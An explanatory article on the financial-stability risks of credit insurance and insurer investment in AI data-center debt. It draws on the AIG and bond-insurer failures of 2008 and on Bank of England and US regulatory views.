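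The most important difference between credit insurance and AIG's swaps is that credit insurers don't have to hand over money just because a loan's market price falls. Suppose insurers cover $5 billion of data center loans and the loans' price falls to 85 cents on the dollar. The insurers owe nothing until a borrower misses a payment and the waiting period ends, whereas sellers of swaps like AIG's might have to hand over about $750 million at once.

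AIG also sold its swaps through a subsidiary that was not an insurance company, so insurance regulators did not make it set money aside for losses. Companies that sell credit insurance to banks normally have to hold capital against each policy. And AIG took the whole risk itself, whereas a large credit policy is split among many insurers, each liable for a small share.

The comparison with AIG holds up better for an insurance group that both covers data center loans and owns data center bonds. AIG's life insurance subsidiaries had invested heavily in mortgage securities, so the fall in the housing market hurt the group both as a seller of protection and as an investor. A single shock to data centers could likewise cause losses on both the insurance and the bonds.

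The specialist bond insurers of 2008 are a closer parallel. MBIA and Ambac at first mainly guaranteed payments on bonds issued by US cities and states, and later also guaranteed mortgage debt. Their main problem was a loss of trust. Once rating agencies took away their AAA ratings, their guarantees were worth less to the banks that had bought them, even where the insurers were still paying claims. Some banks settled for what they could get. Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million from Security Capital Assurance, a struggling bond insurer, to cancel its protection on $3.7 billion of debt. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

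An insurer's downgrade could hurt the banks it covers in a similar way. Under the standardized approach, an insurer's risk weight rises from 50% to 75% if its rating falls from the A range to the BBB range. On $5 billion of cover, that would add $1.25 billion to a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the bank would need another $163 million of capital at a 13% ratio. The bank might have the right to cancel the policy, but it would then need to replace the cover when that would probably be hard to do.

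MBIA and Ambac did little besides guarantee debt, and each had guaranteed debt worth about 100 times its capital. Most big sellers of credit cover today also insure property, ships, cars or liability, and data center loans can be only a small part of their business. A small specialist insurer is more vulnerable, since losses in one industry could use up much of its capital.

On present evidence, a deal like the one Barclays was exploring is far too small to cause a crisis like AIG's. The stronger lesson from 2008 is about insurers as investors. Research cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that insurers with overlapping portfolios were more likely to sell the same corporate bonds during the crisis, which pushed prices down further. If many life insurers own the same AI debt, a few downgrades could set off similar sales.

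### Who pays if an insurer fails?

If a US life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to limits. Other insurers finance these funds, and many states let them deduct part of the cost from their taxes, so taxpayers could share the losses. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that this could turn into a public bailout of bad AI loans, because some of the private equity firms that finance AI projects own life insurers that buy the debt. The article is an opinion piece, and life insurers would have to lose far more than their own capital before such a bailout happened.

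Guaranty funds mainly protect households and generally don't cover a bank's credit insurance. If a bank's insurer failed, the bank would have to claim against the insurer's remaining assets. Lloyd's of London has a central fund that can pay valid claims if the investors behind a syndicate can't.

### What the Bank of England has said

The Bank of England has grown more worried about AI debt over the past year. Its *All chips in!* (October 2025) noted that companies were likely to borrow much of the money for AI infrastructure. Its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) forecast that about half of the spending would need outside finance and warned that a fall in asset prices could lead to losses on loans.

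By November 2026, concern had widened from individual losses to the links between lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to another. The Bank also judged that recent market swings had spread little and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

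The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' obligations exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The total includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that it is not an estimate of losses. Half of Barclays' $10 billion would be about one-eighth of 1% of the total. The guarantees still matter for insured loans because Google's support for Hubbard, for example, is worth less if Google has promised similar support to many other projects and has to pay on several at once.

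"Everybody's priced to be a winner," Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, he added that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits can be almost as bad as none for a construction lender, because the loan comes due on a fixed date.

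### What regulators can and can't see

British regulators are better placed than most to follow an insured loan, because the PRA supervises both banks and insurers. Large banks report their biggest borrowers to it and must tell it how much capital relief they claim from insurance and guarantees.

Routine reports are less useful for spotting a buildup of risk in AI. A bank may report a data center loan under real estate, construction or technology, and the borrower is usually a project company whose name doesn't identify the tenant. Insurers report credit insurance as part of a broad class of business. To find out how much cover depends on Oracle, the PRA would probably have to ask banks and insurers for lists of individual loans and match them, which it has the power to do. Reinsurers based abroad would be harder to include.

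US regulators receive a list of every bond that an insurer owns, but the list doesn't necessarily identify the tenant behind a project. Berry (2026) says in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that life insurers have also moved many of their obligations to offshore reinsurers and to subsidiaries that insure only their own group. This has raised doubts about whether state regulators can judge the investments behind those obligations. The NAIC's new checks, announced in September, cover offshore reinsurance as well as ratings and valuations.

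A system-wide stress test could fill some of the gaps. The Bank of England is running one on private markets, in which banks, asset managers and other investors work out how they would respond to the same scenario, a deep global recession with a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI development. Results are due in 2027. Officials have discussed making AI turmoil the subject of the next exercise, according to Claims Journal, but had not decided by late October. Such a test would reveal the most about credit insurance if insurers had to add up their exposure to each tenant across policies, bonds and reinsurance, and banks had to say what they would do if several of those insurers were downgraded in the same month.
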